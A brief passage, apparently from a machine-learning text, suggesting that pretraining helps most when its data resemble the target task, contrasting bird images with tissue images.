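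Such gains probably depend on how closely the pretraining data resemble the task. Everyday photographs include many birds but have little in common with the tissue images on which pretraining did not help.
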